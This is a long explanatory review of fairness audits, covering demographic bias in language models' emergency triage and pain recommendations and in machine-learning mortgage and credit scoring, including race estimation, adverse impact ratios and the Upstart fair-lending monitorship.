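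Wang and colleagues argue that audits of single models can miss a team's bias, but for race this depends on the kind of audit. A paired test of each model on its own found the gap, as the table shows. Checks that looked at one version of a patient at a time missed it, because each decision was defensible on its own and accuracy was nearly the same for both versions. The models' explanations didn't reveal it either. When the researchers had two of the models give reasons, the final triage level differed between versions in 62 of 720 paired runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

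Even a paired test of the single model found no difference between men and women, but a gap appeared during the discussion. In the hub layout, copies of Qwen3 began to recommend imaging more often for men. The gap moved in ten cases after the first round, each time in men's favour. This is weak evidence that discussion creates a sex gap, because the researchers selected those ten cases for having moved, and the team's final decisions showed no difference by sex.

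The published figures also give little reason to think that discussion makes the racial gap worse. Averaged over the 20 teams, the gap was 0.044 of a level both before and after discussion, so teams seem to keep the gap they start with. Wang and colleagues stress that every model had at least one layout in which the gap grew or stayed the same. But Mistral's gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four layouts before any discussion, when the layout could not yet have had any effect, so differences of this size between layouts are probably chance.

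The stage at which one intervenes therefore matters. Telling the final step to ignore race, or deleting race from the text it reads, moved the gap by at most about 0.02, because the gap was already present in the copies' earlier answers. Telling every copy to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of 20 teams. Deleting race from the text that every copy reads closes the gap by construction, with almost no change in accuracy. Similarly, in *EQUITRIAGE*, removing the patient's name, age and gender cut one model's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%.

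Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy of the model a different racial version of the patient and average out the differences through discussion, partly because other details in a record can reveal race even after the word itself is removed. This shrank the gap between the copies by 67% to 94% in the layout where every copy reads all the others, but widened it for three of the five models in the chain layout.

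### When the shift is towards more urgent care

Suppose a model assigns level 2 to the Black version of a case and level 3 to the White version. The paired answers don't show which level is right. If level 3 is right, Black patients get tests they don't need and other people wait longer. If level 2 is right, the model gives White patients too low a priority, and changing the word to "Black" corrects the mistake.

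Wang and colleagues consider the shift harmful in either case, because care comes to depend on who patients are rather than what they need, and because emergency departments have limited staff and beds. That is a good objection to how the model decides, but it doesn't show which patients are worse off.

For 60 of the cases, the researchers could compare the models' answers with the triage level in the hospital's records. The models tended to underrate urgency, so for four of the five models, the extra urgency given to the Black version brought its rating slightly closer to the recorded level. The extra urgency also produced more overestimates. One model, for example, rated the Black version above the recorded level 14 times and the White version twice.

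The recorded levels are an uncertain standard. Young and Matthews cite a comparison of matched cases in which Black patients received less urgent levels than white patients and waited longer. If nurses in Boston made the same mistake, a model that adds urgency for Black patients would partly offset it, but it would also add urgency for Black patients whom the nurses had rated correctly.

Counting upward and downward errors separately at least shows who faces the more dangerous kind. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one line of background to children's emergency cases and compared each answer with the answer to the original case. When the line said the family needed an interpreter, Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency in 17% of cases and lowered it in 9%. When it said the family spoke English,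 the model raised the urgency in 5% and lowered it in 14%. The English label therefore led the model to treat a child as less urgent more often than the interpreter label did. A count of all changes would obscure this, because the interpreter label changed more answers overall.

They also checked that a stable model was not ignoring everything they added. When they used the extra line to report that the child was having a seizure, a version of Qwen2.5-7B they had further trained on triage cases raised the urgency every time.

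Young and Matthews describe an audit by Jarrett and colleagues that used patient outcomes to judge which changes in priority do harm. It found harmful changes when the record mentioned homelessness, substance use, psychiatric history, frequent visits or age, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance.

### Do newer models treat groups more alike?

Language models' recommendations for pain treatment seem to differ less by race and gender than they used to. American doctors give Black patients less pain relief than white patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn to do the same. Two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, recommended different treatment by race and gender in Q-Pain, a set of cases written by a clinician. In a 2026 audit, Young and Matthews tested 17 recent models on up to 56 cases, 50 of them from Q-Pain. None of the 1,386 comparisons between groups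 was statistically significant after a correction for all of them together. Six were significant under a looser correction for the comparisons within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients.

The result is firmer for pain ratings than for opioid offers. On the Q-Pain cases, ratings differed by at most 0.17 points on a ten-point scale, but the data are consistent with differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white men, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%.

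Emergency decisions show no such improvement. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Mount Sinai test on GPT-5 with 500 cases. GPT-5's recommendations varied with the patient's label at least as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-4o, and more on several measures. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41–73% of cases for similar groups.

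Newer models that reason at length before answering may also rely more on racial stereotypes. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write patient cases for 18 conditions. In 14 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, at least one racial group's share of patients differed from the real US figure by more than 20 percentage points. An earlier study found 12 such conditions for GPT-4. Gender results were similar to GPT-4's. This is only indirect evidence about emergency care, because inventing typical patients is a different task from triaging real ones.

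None of these comparisons measures accuracy. Q-Pain can't measure it well, because the clinician's answer in all 50 cases is to offer the opioid at the low dose. Newer models also aren't always better at triage. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' decisions with nurses' decisions on 1,000 Boston patients. GPT-4o chose the same level as the nurse for 57% of patients, and the newer o3-mini did so for 49%.

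Comparisons of models of roughly the same age have produced conflicting results on whether more accurate models change their answers less often. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions, which changed 20.3% of six models' answers. MedGemma 27B was the most accurate, at 87.1%, and changed the fewest answers, at 16.0%. Some of the changes may reflect confusion rather than bias, because the added sentence described a 45-year-old whenever the question didn't open with an age, even if the patient was a newborn.

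In the children's triage audit, by contrast, a version of MedGemma 27B was among the least stable models, changing the triage level it assigned after 41% of the added lines. Aljohani and colleagues found that neither larger size nor medical training reliably made a model more stable, but when they trained Qwen2.5-7B further on triage cases, its rate of changed levels fell from 16% to 5%.

No published study seems to follow both accuracy and group differences through successive versions of a clinical language model. Such a study would need fixed cases, labels and prompts, like the GPT-5 test, and a reliable triage level for each case. Without the correct triage levels, GPT-5's greater sensitivity to some labels could mean worse decisions for patients with those labels, or better decisions that other patients did not receive.

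## Mortgage default prediction: better forecasts, unequal gains

More accurate predictions usually help patients, because doctors and patients both want to detect disease. Lenders and borrowers have conflicting interests, so a better forecast of default can hurt some borrowers by leading the lender to charge them a higher interest rate or refuse the loan.

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared a traditional statistical model with machine learning for predicting default on American mortgages. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. Other economists have reached different conclusions about whether better models help disadvantaged borrowers, partly because they compared different things.

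### Why better forecasts make some borrowers look riskier

Suppose a lender's old model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default, and 100 of them default. A more flexible model finds a pattern the old one missed, and rates half of the borrowers at 5% and half at 15%. If the new ratings are calibrated, 25 people in the safer half default and 75 in the riskier half. The average rating is still 10% because the number of defaults has not changed, so the new model cannot lower its estimate for some borrowers without raising it for others. In their 2020 slides on *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster and colleagues state the general result that the best predictions from a more flexible model are a "mean-preserving spread" of the old ones, scattered around them with the same average.

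The gain in accuracy depends on how far the predictions spread. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. In the example, the average squared error falls from 0.0900 to 0.0875. The improvement of 0.0025 is the square of 0.05, the distance that each prediction moved.

The spread can fall unevenly on two groups. Say the 1,000 borrowers belong to two groups of equal size:

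| | Group A (500 people) | Group B (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Old rating | 10% | 10% |
| People now rated at 5% | 325 | 175 |
| People now rated at 15% | 175 | 325 |
| New average rating | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| Fall in average squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

If the new ratings are calibrated in each group, forecasts improve equally for both, but most people in group A now look safer and most in group B look riskier. This is because the old model overestimated group A's risk and underestimated group B's.

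This can happen even if group membership has no effect of its own on default. Suppose default is most common among people with either very low or very high values of some measurement. A model that can only fit a straight line overestimates risk in the middle and underestimates it at the extremes. A model that can fit the curve corrects both errors, which raises the predicted risk for people at the extremes. If one group's values vary more, more of its members are at the extremes, so the group's average predicted risk rises.

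### Nine million mortgages

Fuster and colleagues linked data on borrowers' race and income to their credit scores and repayment records for about 9.4 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. Their published error measures imply that about 0.7% of borrowers defaulted.

The old technology in their comparison was logistic regression, which adds up points for each characteristic of the borrower and the loan and converts the total into a probability. They made it somewhat flexible by dividing income, credit score and loan size relative to house value into bands. The new technology was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can learn, for example, that a low credit score matters more at some incomes than at others. Neither model used race, but both used the loan's actual interest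 rate, which reflects some of what the original lender knew.

On loans held back for testing, AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.863, meaning that about six or seven more pairs of borrowers in every thousand were ranked correctly. The overall gain was small, but predictions changed unequally across racial and ethnic groups. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Fuster and colleagues reported that about 65% of White and Asian borrowers had a lower predicted default risk under the random forest than under the old model, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

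More than half of borrowers can have their predicted risk fall without changing the average, as long as the increases for the others are larger. For example, if predicted risk fell from 10% to 8% for 65% of borrowers, it would have to rise from 10% to nearly 14% on average for the other 35% to keep the overall average at 10%.

These shares do not show that the random forest was less accurate for anyone. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), whose later study *Credit Scores* reaches a more favourable conclusion about machine learning, describe the mortgage study as finding that predictions improved for every racial group. The mortgage study therefore does not show an absolute loss, and any harm has to come from how lenders use the predictions.

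### What lenders would charge

To estimate that harm, Fuster and colleagues simulated a market in which competition forces lenders to charge the lowest rate at which they break even. Suppose a lender makes a one-year loan of $100, pays 4% for the money and gets back $70 if the borrower defaults. If P is the risk of default and R the interest rate, it breaks even when

(1 − P) × (1 + R) + P × 0.70 = 1.04.

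Borrowers with a 10% default risk pay a break-even interest rate of 7.8%. If a new model splits them into groups with risks of 5% and 15%, the groups pay 5.8% and 10.0%. The average rate is then 7.9%, slightly higher than before, because the break-even rate rises faster as the risk increases.

A higher rate also makes repayment harder, so in the simulation the risk of default rises with the rate. The lender refuses borrowers on whom it can't break even at any rate. The effect of the rate on default is hard to measure because lenders charge more to people they already think are risky. Fuster and colleagues therefore used only fully documented loans backed by the government-sponsored mortgage companies, where lenders rely less on private impressions. In their data the effect looked about 1.7 times as large as earlier causal research suggested, so they scaled it down.

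The table shows the results. The rate spread is the borrower's interest rate minus the average rate at the time, in percentage points.

| Borrowers | Approved, old model | Approved, random forest | Rate spread, old model | Rate spread, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| Other | 88.9% | 89.5% | −0.083 | −0.088 |
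| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

Approvals rose in every group, and rose most among Black borrowers. The wider spread of predictions can also explain this. If a lender refuses anyone with a risk above 8%, it refuses everyone the old model rated at 10%, but accepts the half of them the new model rates at 5%. A group with many refused borrowers has more people who could benefit in this way. If the limit were 12%, the lender would accept everyone the old model rated at 10%, but would refuse half of them after switching to the new model.

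Average interest rates, however, fell for White and Asian borrowers and rose for Black and Hispanic borrowers. The gap between Black and White non-Hispanic borrowers grew from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points, or from about $210 to $300 a year on a $200,000 loan.

These figures date from September 2020, and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2021) repeats them in *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality*. The abstract of the 2022 article gives no numbers, but it confirms that Black and Hispanic borrowers gain less often and that machine learning increases differences in rates between and within groups. The final estimates may differ slightly from those in the table.

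### Higher prices or different borrowers?

The simulation shows an outcome loss on price and a gain in access, but the averages in the table overstate the price loss because they cover only approved borrowers, and the two models approve different people. Black and Hispanic borrowers whom only the random forest would approve pay a spread of about 1.00 point, compared with 0.72 for those whom only the old model would approve. Adding high-rate borrowers raises a group's average even if nobody else pays more, and the people added would otherwise have had no mortgage.

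Fuster and colleagues also give averages for people whom both models would approve. Among Black and Hispanic borrowers, the spread rose only from −0.04 to −0.03, or about $20 a year on a $200,000 loan. Among White and Asian borrowers, it fell from −0.10 to −0.12. So the gap widened even among people approved by both models, but mostly because White and Asian borrowers paid less.

Individual borrowers could gain or lose much more than these averages suggest. Among Black and Hispanic borrowers approved by both models, the standard deviation of the spread (a measure of how much it varies between borrowers) rose from 0.31 to 0.37 points. It rose less among White and Asian borrowers, from 0.27 to 0.30. Some Black and Hispanic borrowers would also lose access, although more would gain it.

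Everyone in the data had received a mortgage, so the old model's 77.7% approval rate for Black borrowers means it would have refused more than a fifth of those whom lenders had accepted. Because the data leave out rejected applicants (the selective labels problem), the study cannot show how a new model would affect all Black applicants, including those most likely to be affected by a change in who gets a loan.

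### Does the model reconstruct race?

A flexible model could produce unequal results by inferring borrowers' race from their other characteristics, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Suppose that Black borrowers are more likely to default than others with the same income, for reasons that the data do not record, and that they more often have either very low or very high incomes. A straight-line model cannot use this pattern to identify them, but a flexible model can predict more defaults at both extremes. Lenders using it would then charge people for their race, even though race is not an input. The unequal results could instead arise because the flexible model describes the relationship between permitted characteristics and default more accurately.

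Fuster and colleagues separated these explanations by adding race to the old model, then replacing that model with a random forest that also used race. If the random forest predicted better because it reconstructed race, adding race to the old model should have produced most of the improvement. Adding race raised AUC from 0.8569 to 0.8573, and switching to the random forest raised it to 0.8641, so race accounted for only about 6% of the total gain. Reversing the order of the steps barely changed the conclusion.

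They also let the old model weigh other characteristics differently by race. Race then accounted for about 8% of the improvement in AUC, but 31% of the improvement in a measure of how many predicted defaults were real. Flexibility still accounted for more of the improvement than race on both measures, though race's share on the second was well above the column's estimate of below 10%.

The test has a weakness, because overall accuracy mostly reflects the majority of borrowers. Adding race to the colorectal cancer model barely changed its AUC but changed the ranking of many Black patients. Reconstructing race could likewise add little to a mortgage model's accuracy and still matter for Black borrowers. The random forest was somewhat better than the old model at predicting whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic, with an AUC of 0.753 against 0.749. However, the 2022 abstract attributes both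 the gain in accuracy and the changes in simulated interest rates mainly to flexibility.

If that is right, checking that a lender has left out race, as US fair-lending law requires, will not prevent the unequal price changes.

### Borrowers with short credit files

A flexible model can only find patterns in the information it has, and lenders know less about some borrowers than others. Borrowers with "thin" credit files, such as one credit card and two years of history, form a context-defined subgroup. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, argue that thin files and other uninformative records are a major reason credit scores work less well for minority and low-income applicants.

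They drew on credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017, linked to names and addresses from which they estimated race and ethnicity. Unlike Fuster and colleagues, they included people whose mortgage applications had failed. They could not observe whether these applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether the applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the following two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one such loan or other credit product on file. Among people who did get mortgages, default on other loans was closely related to default on the mortgage, which supports the substitution.

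VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score, had a 7% lower AUC for minority applicants than for others, and a 9% lower AUC for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. The score therefore already ranks people less accurately within these groups.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether better modelling could close the gaps. They trained logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost, another tree-based method, on about 365,000 applicants, with up to 219 variables for the tree-based models. They also trained a separate model for each group, in case minority borrowers followed different patterns, and gave minority borrowers more weight, in case the models had seen too few of them. Neither change made much difference, and the separate models relied on similar variables in similar ways.

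The contents of the files mattered more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was 0.82 for people who had never defaulted and 0.72 for people with a past severe default. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a severe default on file.

Blattner and Nelson divided applicants into nine types of credit file, based on past defaults, file thickness and whether the file included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of file types accounted for 46% of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants. Most of the rest came from people who had never defaulted, perhaps because unstable incomes make a first default harder to predict. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, did not reduce the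 gap.

### What an unreliable score costs a good borrower

An unreliable score hurts people who are safer than their group's average, because it gives them no convincing way to prove it. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, the estimate of a borrower's risk falls between the group's average and the borrower's own score. If the score is the only information, its weight is

V/(V + N),

where V is the variance of true risk in the group and N is the variance of the score's random error. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of this error is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Suppose that V is 1 in both groups and N is 0.5 for non-minority applicants. N is then about 2.4 for minority applicants. An applicant who scores 30 points above the group average gets credit for 20 of those points in the non-minority group, but only nine in the minority group.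 People who score below average benefit from the same uncertainty.

Blattner and Nelson estimated the errors using the fact that banks approve more loans shortly before regulators examine how well they serve local communities. How these extra borrowers near the cut-off repay helps show how well lenders distinguish good risks from bad ones. In their simulation, making scores equally reliable for all groups would reduce the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it was inefficient to refuse.

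Refusing a loan also leaves the next lender with less information, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a repayment record. Auditors can check for this problem without knowing anyone's race by comparing results for thin and thick credit files. An audit by race alone would obscure it, because many White borrowers have thin files too.

### A model that helped disadvantaged borrowers most

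Albanesi and Vamossy reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what better models can do. They used quarterly credit records from 2004 to 2015 for a representative panel of one million American households. Their model combines a neural network with decision trees and uses 79 variables from credit files to predict whether a person will be at least 90 days late on any debt in the next two years. They trained it on one quarter's data, tested it on data from two years later, and compared it with a widely used commercial credit score.

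They didn't have individuals' race for the whole panel, so they counted people as minority if they lived in a postal area where more than half of residents were Black or Hispanic. The table shows AUC for each group.

| Group | Commercial score | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-income fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 | 0.120 |
| Higher-income people | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.041 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 | 0.057 |
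| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.048 |
| Minority areas | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Other areas | 0.864 | 0.910 | 0.046 |

Accuracy rose in every group, and the gaps narrowed. Albanesi and Vamossy attribute this to better use of poor records. They define a thin file as one with less than ten years of history or fewer than three types of credit. Thin files are held by 93% of the lowest-income fifth, 64% of people in minority areas and 47% of people elsewhere. They calculated that if low-income people had the same mix of thin and thick files as everyone else, the commercial score's AUC for them would rise by 0.040, while the new model's would not rise at all.

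The new model also ranked disadvantaged people higher on average. Low-income people rose by about 4.5 percentiles, young people by 2.3 and people in minority areas by 1.0. This may be partly because the new model gives less weight to the length of a person's credit history, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in its rankings, compared with 15% in commercial scores.

A higher ranking could improve access to credit. About 34% of people with a prime commercial score who recently applied for a credit card got one, compared with 17% of people with a subprime score, after adjusting for age and location. Albanesi and Vamossy found better predictions and higher rankings, but they did not observe interest rates or simulate how lenders would respond to the new ranking, so their results don't show whether borrowers would get better loans.

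### Why the conclusions differ

The three studies compared different models, people and outcomes:

| | Fuster and colleagues | Blattner and Nelson | Albanesi and Vamossy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Borrowers who got a mortgage | Mortgage applicants, including those refused | People with a credit file |
| Comparison | Two methods with almost the same inputs | Ordinary models with separate or reweighted ones | A commercial score with a new model |
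| Default | On the mortgage, within three years | On other loans, within two years | On any debt, within two years |
| Main result | Changes in predicted risk, approvals and rates | Gaps in AUC | Changes in AUC and ranking |

The studies disagree less than they seem to. Albanesi and Vamossy's gains in AUC do not contradict the simulated mortgage market, because a group can gain accuracy and still face higher prices, as in the example with groups A and B. The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. Fuster and colleagues changed the method but used almost the same information, which raised AUC by less than 0.01. Albanesi and Vamossy gained 0.05 over a commercial score whose exact inputs and training data are secret, so some of that gain could come from better inputs or more recent training data rather than machine learning.

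The findings on thin files do conflict. Blattner and Nelson's tree-based models did about as well as VantageScore and had similar gaps between groups, while Albanesi and Vamossy's model greatly reduced the gaps. One possible reason is that Albanesi and Vamossy tested everyone with a credit file, including many people who had already stopped paying. At any time, 7.8% of their sample had a debt at least 90 days overdue, and 18.4% counted as defaulting over the next two years, so up to four in ten of the "defaults" may have begun before the prediction. People in the new model's riskiest class defaulted 88% to 95% of the time, whatever their commercial score, which suggests that many were already in default.

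Separating people with an overdue account from the rest raises AUC, probably most among low-income people, 36% of whom had one, compared with 13% of others. But this separation is less useful to a mortgage lender, who can see an unpaid debt in the credit file. A test limited to people who were up to date on their payments, using the same commercial score and the same inputs for both models, would show whether machine learning can make up for a thin credit file. There seems to be no such test from 2025 or 2026.

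The evidence on mortgages is more consistent. Albanesi and Vamossy matched some of their credit files to mortgage records that include each borrower's race. In this sample, the new model lowered the ranking of Black and Hispanic borrowers by about one percentile more than that of other mortgage borrowers, while low-income and young borrowers still did better than the rest. Albanesi and Vamossy suggest that a mortgage improves a conventional credit score more than it improves the new model's ranking, and that Black and Hispanic people who obtain one are an especially select group. The switch from postal areas to individual records of race could also have contributed, because a postal area is a weak indicator of any one resident's race. The loss is small, about five or six points of credit score, but in the same direction as the one Fuster and colleagues found.

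## Lending audits in practice: estimated race and the search for less discriminatory models

US lenders have to record applicants' race for most home mortgages, which is why so much of the research on default models uses mortgage data. For most other loans, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation forbid lenders to ask about race. A lender that wants to audit its car loans, credit cards or personal loans by race therefore has to estimate each applicant's race.

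### Estimating race from a name and an address

Lending audits usually estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, explained its three-step version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014).

1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of about 150,000 names, which gives the racial breakdown of the people who have each one. For example, 73% of people called Smith are non-Hispanic White.
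2. Look up the address, and find what share of the country's adults of each race live in that neighbourhood.
3. Multiply the two figures for each race, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose, for simplicity, that 73% of people called Smith are White and the other 27% are Black. An applicant called Smith lives in a neighbourhood with 2 of every million White adults in the country and 20 of every million Black adults. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching neighbourhood figure gives 0.73 × 2 = 1.46 for White and 0.27 × 20 = 5.40 for Black. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 5.40 / (1.46 + 5.40), or 79%, compared with 27% from the surname alone.

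The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications with reported race. The AUC was 0.95 for identifying Black applicants and 0.94 for Hispanic applicants, but only 0.68 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The method overestimated the share of Black applicants at 7.5%, compared with a reported 6.2%, probably because census figures describe the whole population and mortgage applicants are more often White. Another 12% of the original sample dropped out, nearly all because the applicant's surname was not on the list.

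Some auditors turn the probabilities into firm labels, for example by counting people as Black only if the probability is at least 80%. The Smith in the example would then count as not Black. In the CFPB's data, an 80% cut-off labelled 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, of whom 7,230 had reported being Hispanic. It missed 35% of the 11,073 applicants who had reported this.

### The adverse impact ratio

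Auditors usually compare groups' approval rates using the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. If a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, and many lenders use a threshold of 0.90.

The ratio is insensitive when a lender approves almost everyone. Approval rates of 95% and 99% give a ratio of 0.96, although the first group is refused five times as often. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since it compares decisions without accounting for who would have repaid.

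Estimated race can make a ratio look much better than it is. In this invented example, the lender approves 60% of Black and 80% of White applicants in both neighbourhoods:

| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants (approved) | 400 (240) | 100 (60) |
| White applicants (approved) | 100 (80) | 400 (320) |
| All applicants (approved) | 500 (320) | 500 (380) |

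The auditor sees only the bottom row and the estimated probabilities, which are correct: 80% Black in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. Auditors commonly count each applicant as a fraction of a person in each group. The estimated approval rate is then (0.8 × 320 + 0.2 × 380)/500 = 66.4% for Black applicants and 73.6% for White applicants. The estimated ratio is 0.90, compared with a true ratio of 0.75, because the approved White applicants in the first neighbourhood count mostly as Black.

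Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, recommend fitting a line instead. In the example, the approval rate falls from 76% to 64% as the probability of being Black rises from 20% to 80%. Extending that line to probabilities of 0% and 100% gives the true approval rates, 80% and 60%.

The line gives the right answer only if names and addresses are related to approval through race alone. This condition fails if, for example, people in one neighbourhood have lower incomes than people of the same race elsewhere. Fisher and colleagues therefore dropped the address and adjusted the starting probabilities for income. On Los Angeles mortgage data from 2023, the typical error in the Black–White ratio fell from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. They also cite a study of small-business loans that found an approval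 gap of 1.4 points when weighting by BISG probabilities and 2.3 points when using race estimates based on images.

### The monitoring of Upstart

Upstart runs an online platform that decides on personal loans for banks and investors. Its model uses applicants' education as well as their credit files. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this penalised people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the finding, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model and publish the results.

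Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as others. Relman Colfax did not test the effect of these changes.

The audit followed the three questions that US courts ask about disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. Does the model disadvantage the group? Does it serve a legitimate business need? If so, would another model serve that need with less harm? Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

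Relman Colfax estimated race with BISG and found an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in early 2021. No other group it tested had a ratio that low, and differences in interest rates were below its threshold for concern. The public reports omit the ratios. The analysis also used the fractional counting that hid much of the gap in the example above, so the true gap for Black applicants may have been larger, and a group with a measured ratio just above 0.90 could have a true ratio below it.

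The monitor then searched for alternatives by removing combinations of inputs and retraining the model with different settings. It would not recommend a model that pushed another group below 0.90, but it would accept small losses that stayed above that threshold. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two candidate models. The error score covers both default and early repayment, and a higher score is worse.

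| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Borrowers accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher, but apparently still below 0.90 | At least 0.90 |

Both models would have earned Upstart more in fees, but the banks and investors would have borne the expected loss. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model was exactly right, although it overpredicted defaults in the monitor's tests. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. Model 4 missed more defaulters, but a larger share of the people it flagged did default.

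Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already replaced the model under review. Nobody observed either alternative's effect on real applicants. The monitor did not check whether Model 2 predicted less accurately for some groups, so the audit cannot show whether the extra approvals came with an absolute loss.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. But the company and the monitor could not agree on when an alternative is accurate enough, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

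A model's error score varies with the loans used to test it. The monitor estimated that the average score of Upstart's model would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about two times in three. It argued that Upstart, since it was willing to use a model with that much uncertainty, should accept an alternative whose average score fell within the same range. Model 2's average score was within that range, but Model 4's was not.

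Upstart wanted to test both models on the same loans and look at the difference in their scores. This is the better way to find out whether one model is more accurate. If some sets of loans are harder to predict than others, both models' scores may swing by 10 points from set to set while one model stays five points ahead.

The monitor replied that a real difference can still be too small to matter. That is true, but the monitor's range does not measure whether a difference matters to a business. Testing on more data would narrow the range and make it harder for a fairer model to qualify, even if nothing about the loans had changed. The monitor's figure fell from 10 points to about 5 when it allowed for Upstart's more extensive testing, and Model 2 then passed by only 0.2. Upstart usually required an improvement of at least one point before replacing a model, which suggests that it cared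 about differences much smaller than 10 points.

One experiment supports the monitor. It compared a standard model with a less discriminatory one, both trained on older loans. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse than the standard one on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had used later data, including the 2019 loans, to decide which inputs to remove, which may have given the less discriminatory model an unfair advantage.

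Upstart's standard also has the practical drawback that a lender will rarely adopt an alternative model, however long it searches. The lender builds its model to do as well as possible on one measure, so nearly any alternative will do slightly worse on it and be rejected.

US law has never set a number for how much performance a lender must give up to use a less discriminatory model. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that lenders set different limits themselves. Some accept a loss of one or two percentage points on their chosen measure, some accept any loss within the current model's margin of error, and some accept an alternative that still beats an earlier version of their system.

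### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, as COMPAS and the count of prior offences nearly did. In lending, the choice between such models matters most for applicants close to the cut-off. Suppose a lender has 800 White and 200 Black applicants and can make 700 loans. Of these applicants, 560 White and 100 Black applicants are clear approvals. That leaves 40 loans for 80 borderline applicants, half of them White and half Black, who are equally likely to default.

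If the model happens to favour the White borderline applicants, the lender approves 75% of White and 50% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If it favours the Black borderline applicants instead, the lender approves 70% of each group. The expected number of defaults is the same in both cases. Real models seldom differ this much, but small changes in inputs or settings can move many people across a cut-off. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore argues that a less discriminatory alternative exists in nearly all cases of disparate impact, and that companies should have to look for one.

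Finding a less discriminatory model is harder in practice because using race in the decision is illegal. The lender cannot simply choose the Black applicants from the borderline group, so it has to find permitted inputs that lead to a similar result.

The search can also produce false successes. If a lender trains hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by chance, and it may return with new applicants. For this reason, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that a purely numerical definition of a better model cannot work without fresh test data, and that the law has to rely partly on what is reasonable. They also show that accuracy limits how far a gap can shrink. If 90% of one group and 72% of another would repay, a perfect model would approve exactly those people. The ratio of the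 two approval rates would then be 0.80, and a model could reach a higher ratio only by making mistakes.

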